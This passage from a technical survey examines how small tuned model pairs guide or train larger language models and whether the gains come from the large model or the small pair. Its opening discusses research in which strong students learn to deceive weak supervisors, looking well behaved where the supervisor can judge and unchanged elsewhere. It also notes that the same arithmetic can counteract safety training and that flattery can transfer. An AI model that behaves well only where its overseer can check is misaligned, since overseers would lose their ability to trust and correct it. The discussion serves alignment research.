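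Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the deception score by training only on the supervisor's correct and confident labels, but this didn't work. They suggest that the student may still infer where its supervisor is weak. However, the filter also removes most examples of cases the supervisor doesn't know, which leaves the competing goal as the main influence on the student in those cases. Giving less weight to uncertain labels also had little effect.

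When the weak model supervised a medium-sized one, which then supervised the strong one, the deception score fell and accuracy improved, but the problem did not disappear. Each result comes from a single training run. In preference tuning, the strong students often failed to outperform their supervisors.

These experiments don't show that a large model will deceive a small guide during decoding. Steering and search don't change the large model's weights, so it can't learn from the guidance where the guide is weak. But when the guide gives two responses equal log-ratios, as with the two cities in the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large model's odds between them stay the same, even if they favour a harmful response. So even without deception, the result could look well behaved on everything the guide can judge and be unchanged elsewhere.

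The concern applies more directly to methods that train the large model on the small pair's signal, such as WSPO and Direct-OPD. It would be greatest if developers combined that signal with another goal, as in Yang and colleagues' conflict settings.

### Safety and honesty

A guide that makes answers more helpful may have learned nothing about safety. On RewardBench's safety comparisons, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was right 50.5% of the time after DPO on UltraFeedback, which is about chance. After DPO on Chatbot Arena votes it was right only 33.3% of the time, so it usually favoured the less safe response. Training on the Helpful-Harmless dialogues, which cover safety directly, raised the figure to 68.2%. The explicit rewards were only 2 to 6 points better, so the training data mattered more than the type of reward.

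The earlier results on guided models are consistent with this. The gains on ToxiGen and in *ALIGNBEAM* came from safety-tuned guides. Zhou and colleagues' gains on AlpacaEval came from general-purpose guides, and they don't show that the steered models became safer. People can also use the same arithmetic to counteract a model's safety training.

The main evidence on honesty so far comes from TruthfulQA, where a model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer. A test of honesty therefore also needs questions that the large model can answer and the small one can't. If guidance made the large model decline those too, its caution would reflect the small model's lack of knowledge.

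## Whether the gains come from the small model or were already in the large one

When a small pair improves a large model, elicitation and upward transfer predict different things. Four tests could tell them apart:

| Test | If the large model already had it | If it came from the small pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the unguided large model many times | Some samples already show the improvement | Practically none do |
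| Prompt it in general terms, or show it a few examples | Much the same gain | Little or no gain |
| Choose tasks that the large model can't do | The gain disappears | The gain remains if the tuning covered those tasks |
| Tune the small model towards something different | The result hardly changes | The result changes to match |

A prompting test must account for how much information the prompt supplies. "Answer carefully" adds almost none, so if that prompt works, the large model could already produce careful answers. If the large model follows a prompt that lists a company's style rules, it could already write that way but lacked the rules. A small pair tuned on the same rules would supply the same missing information.

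### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-N sampling is the clearest case of elicitation, because the large model writes every candidate without help. A response can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, so selection can raise its probability by at most a factor of $N$.

The average change is smaller. To calculate it, rank the large model's possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $N$ samples lands at rank $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its KL divergence from the large model is

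$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many researchers treat it as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long answers, where the same text rarely appears twice, the formula is close to exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

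For 16 samples, the KL divergence is at most 1.84 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Even so small a divergence can accompany a large change in behaviour if the large model already behaves that way occasionally. Suppose it refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and the small pair always ranks a refusal highest. The best of 16 samples is then a refusal 81% of the time. But if the large model refuses only once in 10,000 attempts, selection raises the refusal rate to only 0.16%.

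Beirami and colleagues show that when the small pair chooses chunk by chunk, the limit applies to each chunk, so the total limit grows with the expected number of chunks. Picking one of 16 candidates at each of 20 chunks can move the model by up to about 37 nats. Twenty of the 30-token chunks that Zhou and colleagues used in weak-to-strong search make a 600-token answer. Each chunk can become up to 16 times as likely, and the whole answer can become up to $16^{20}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as likely. The large model still writes every chunk, so the output never contains a step that the model would not sample. But the model might never have combined those steps by itself, so a gain from chunk-level search is weaker evidence of elicitation than a gain from best-of-N.

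Adding logits has no such limit. If tuning made a token 1,000 times as likely relative to every alternative in the small model, then at $w=1$ that token's probability in the large model would rise from 0.001 to about 0.5. DExperts prevents this at any single step by restricting the choice to the large model's likely tokens.

Training goes further because it changes the weights, and the change carries over to prompts outside the training data. Direct-OPD begins with samples from the original large model, then draws new samples from the changed model after each update. After many updates, the model can produce text that the original would never have written.

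Divergence alone doesn't show where an improvement came from. A large model could acquire an arbitrary preference with a divergence of one nat if it already acted on that preference occasionally. It could also diverge by 30 nats in shifting towards careful reasoning that a short prompt would have produced.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The debate over the superficial alignment hypothesis bears on the prompting test. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed the hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and skills in pre-training, and that ordinary tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. The paper's main evidence was that SFT on only 1,000 examples gave good results.

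For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 instructions and checked how the untuned model would have ranked each token the chat model chose. The chosen token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Tokens outside the top three were mostly words like "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise an answer or begin a refusal. The untuned model would also have chosen most of the factual words. The two models differed most early in the response. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results.

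URIAL replaces tuning with a prompt that puts a system message and the same three worked examples in front of every request. With this prompt, the untuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or outscored their tuned versions on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets.

The token counts make tuning look more superficial than it is. At each position the untuned model is given everything the chat model has written so far, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could have produced the same answer on its own. About 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would still not be the untuned model's first choice, and a single one can change everything after it. The word "cannot" may only affect the style of an answer about cooking, but in reply to a request for a weapon it determines whether the model complies.

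Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's examples to open by acknowledging the question, go through the points in detail and close with a summary that includes safety warnings. People and judge models generally reward answers like these, so the examples also provide more than a format. URIAL's success is good evidence that the untuned models could already write such answers, but the information about which answers to write came from the examples.

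Prompting a large model has had mixed results compared with guiding it with a small one. Prompting matched nudging on Fei and colleagues' open-ended requests, but in Song and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval it gained less than half as much as starting responses with a small model's openings. A better prompt might close that gap, so a prompt's failure is weaker evidence about where the gains come from than its success would be.

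### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The small pairs in most of the reasoning experiments come from RL on problems with checkable answers. If RL only makes a small model find its existing solutions more often, the pair is unlikely to hold an ability that a larger model of the same family lacks. Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether RL does only this, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

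Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises the success rate to 40% on one and cuts it to zero on the other. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 20%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared public RL models with the models they started from, mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In all three areas, the RL models were better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could.

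A model can reach the right number by luck in 128 attempts, so they also read the reasoning on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. Programming results followed the same pattern, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. They also report that the starting model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, but this check used only two AIME problems.

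Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what it means. RL typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the best estimate of the model's chance of success on a single try is 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Most updates are on such problems, so pass@256 would fall overall even if the model were learning to solve some new ones.

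Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of competition problems for 20 passes through the data. On two harder benchmarks, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, a fair number of problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Training only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

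These findings weaken the argument from falling averages, but they don't establish that the model gained new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, it will usually succeed within 256 attempts, and the problem will look newly solvable. Some problems will also look newly solvable by chance when researchers sample the same model twice. And when all eight answers are wrong, the update can only make wrong answers less likely, which may just raise the chance of right answers that the model could already produce.

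A result in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is harder to explain as elicitation. On a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. It solved all of them after RL in several stages on 742 training puzzles. If the starting model's success rate had been 1 in 4,000, the chance of no successes in those 12,800 attempts would have been about 4%. The paper cites a similar finding from ProRL, an earlier project that used letter puzzles on which the starting model did badly.

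The evidence suggests that ordinary RL on mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but that RL can also build new skills under favourable conditions. The small pairs that Feng and colleagues used come from RL on mathematics, so their gains more likely came from eliciting abilities the large model already had. A pair from a small model that had learned to solve Manufactoria puzzles would be a much better test of whether new skills can transfer from a small model to a larger one. If that pair enabled a larger model to solve puzzles it had previously failed thousands of times, the ability would almost certainly have come from the small model.

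Imitation, by contrast, seems to have taught a model new ways of reasoning in one study. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts each was allowed. This result also limits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the teacher was far stronger than the student.

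### Two theories of what the large model contributes

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified version of learning from a weak model's scores. A response is a list of $d$ numbers. Its true reward is the sum of its rewards on several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the space of responses. For each task, the strong model has learned from pre-training a smaller, $s$-dimensional region that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The weak model has learned the direction for one task. The strong model then generates responses, mostly within the region for that task, and trains on the weak model's scores for them.

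They prove that the strong model finds the direction after roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples, regardless of $d$. It also retains what it had learned about the other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning can overwrite the directions of similar tasks. In a simulation with $d=1{,}024$ and $s=128$, the relevant parts of the strong model reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect, and the parts for the other task stayed near 1.

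Awano and Suzuki describe this as eliciting latent knowledge, but in their account the knowledge comes from both models. The strong model provides the region to search, and the weak model provides the direction. This fits the case where a large model can write in many styles and learns from a small one which style people want.

The theory doesn't explain why a large model would outperform the weak model that guides it on the weak model's own task. The strong model's error on the target direction has a lower bound that depends on the weak model's errors. The strong model surpasses the weak one only in retaining its other abilities. The proof also requires two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs and a reward curve that is symmetric around zero, and it covers only the first layer. The weak model supplies scores directly, without the subtraction that a pair of small models makes possible.

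Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, start from a different assumption. A model answers by first settling on a hidden concept, such as a persona or a way of working, and then writing an answer in that manner. Tuning changes how often it picks each concept and leaves its skill within each one alone. In their notation, $k$ is the concept, $p$ is the strong model before tuning and $q$ is the ideal tuned version:

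$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_k q(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k)$$

Small pairs fit easily into this picture, although Somerstep and colleagues mention weak-to-strong search and WSPO only in passing. Suppose models answer either carefully or hastily, and tuning raises the small model's share of careful answers from 10% to 50%. If the log-ratio depends only on which manner an answer has, the tilted distribution at $w=1$ works out like this:

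| | Careful answers | Accuracy when careful | Accuracy when hasty | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned | 10% | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Small, tuned | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Large, before help | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Large, tilted | 69% | 90% | 50% | 78% |

This is a strictly weak-to-strong case. The large model gains 20 points, but its accuracy does not improve within either manner of answering. The small pair adds only the information that careful answers are better.

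Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two common methods stay biased no matter how much data is used. Training the strong model on the weak model's answers copies the weak model's errors. Having the strong model rewrite those answers keeps the strong model's skill but doesn't fully correct the mix of concepts. An idealised procedure avoids both problems by identifying the concepts in each model, matching them, and combining the weak model's mix of concepts with the strong model's skill.

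They tried all three methods on a toy task in which GPT-4o-mini had to adopt a persona from small models' answers. Training on the answers made it less accurate, and rewriting them transferred the persona only partly. They approximated the idealised procedure by clustering GPT-4o-mini's own answers and training it on the cluster nearest the small models' answers. This transferred the persona without losing accuracy, but the experiment assumes that GPT-4o-mini already mixes the wanted persona with an unwanted one. The theory shows how a large gain could arise without any transfer of skill, but it can't show that real gains arise this way, because it assumes that no skill is transferred.

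### Knowing what people want and being disposed to do it

A large model can have the skill to satisfy a preference, and even predict that people hold it, without being disposed to act on it. For example, it may be able to write blunt criticism and correctly predict that authors want it, yet still flatter them. If a pair of small models makes the large model blunt, the pair has elicited a skill and transferred a disposition. Calling the whole change elicitation would leave out the disposition, which matters most for alignment because developers care about what a model does unprompted.

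Researchers could test whether the unguided large model already knows what people prefer by showing it pairs of responses and asking which one people would choose. If it agrees with people at least as often as the small pair's log-ratio does, it had little to learn from the small models about those preferences. This is plausible for general helpfulness, because the large models in many experiments had already been instruction-tuned, but a large model could only guess at a company's private rules.

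A transferred disposition can be a bad one. If the small model learned to flatter, the large model will flatter more skilfully.

### Applying the tests to the methods

Best-of-N sampling gives the strongest evidence that the gains were already in the large models. For GPT-3.5 and the two 70B models, Zhou and colleagues had the pair of small models choose among four answers from the large model. Choosing among four can make any answer at most four times as likely, so the gains of 0.6 to 3.6 points came from text that the large models already wrote fairly often. The full chunk-level search gained up to 4.7 points on the same models, and some of that gain could come from answers the models would almost never have completed on their own.

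Experiments that add logits support both explanations. The scale-separation experiment suggests that the large model already had the facts. The clearest case of transfer from the small model to the large one is the four hash signs in Liu and colleagues' work, since no general prompt would produce them. Their news experiment is weaker evidence that facts can transfer too.

When a small model writes only a small share of the tokens, as in nudging, most of the gain on reasoning tasks seems to come from eliciting abilities the large model already had. Giving the large model a few worked examples would be an easy way to check whether this also holds for joining the last letters of words, which neither Gemma model could do alone.

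Among the training methods, WSPO's length experiment transferred a preference from the small model to the large one. ConG's capability-gap result doesn't favour either explanation, because the better guides also wrote better training text. In on-policy training, the gain from two weaker models suggests that training drew out skills the larger model already had, since neither weaker model is likely to have mathematical skills that the larger one lacks. Some of Feng and colleagues' large models had low token overlap with their small teachers, which also suggests that they did not simply copy the teachers. The natural way to test which explanation fits Yu and colleagues' main result is to compare the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode.

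The question doesn't arise for weight extrapolation, which involves no small model.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Most studies in this literature compare a method with its rivals, which shows how well the method works but not why. Five controls would give more evidence about where the gains come from.

As a control, researchers could tune a second small model on the same preference data with the labels shuffled, so that it sees the same text but learns no preference. Any gain from using this model in the pair must come from the search or the extra training. *ALIGNBEAM* reports a similar test using a guide with no safety tuning.

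One test is to swap $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, which requires no extra training. If the small model's tuning determines the direction of the change, the large model should now change in the opposite direction. If the large model improves with the pair in either order, the tuning isn't the cause.

Zhou and colleagues tried guiding beam search with the large models' own probabilities, which hardly helped. That rules out the explanation that the gains come simply from searching for more probable text, but a model's probabilities measure what it is likely to write rather than its estimate of what people want. A stronger test would replace the small pair with the large model run with and without a prompt such as "give the most helpful answer". If this worked as well as a small pair, the large model would not have needed the small one's preferences.

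Feng and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem to measure average accuracy, and the same samples could be used to compare pass@32 before and after guidance. If guidance raises average accuracy but not pass@k, it is making existing solutions more frequent. To claim a new ability, researchers would need problems that the large model fails in hundreds or thousands of attempts. They would also need to sample the unguided model again to measure how many of those problems it solves by chance.

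AlpacaEval mostly rewards qualities that instruction-tuned models already aim for. A better test would use two small models with opposite, arbitrary preferences that the large model doesn't hold, one tuned to give every measurement in metric units and the other in imperial. The large model can already use both systems, so the result wouldn't depend on its ability. If the large model follows whichever small model guides it, even on topics missing from the small models' training data, the preference came from the small model.
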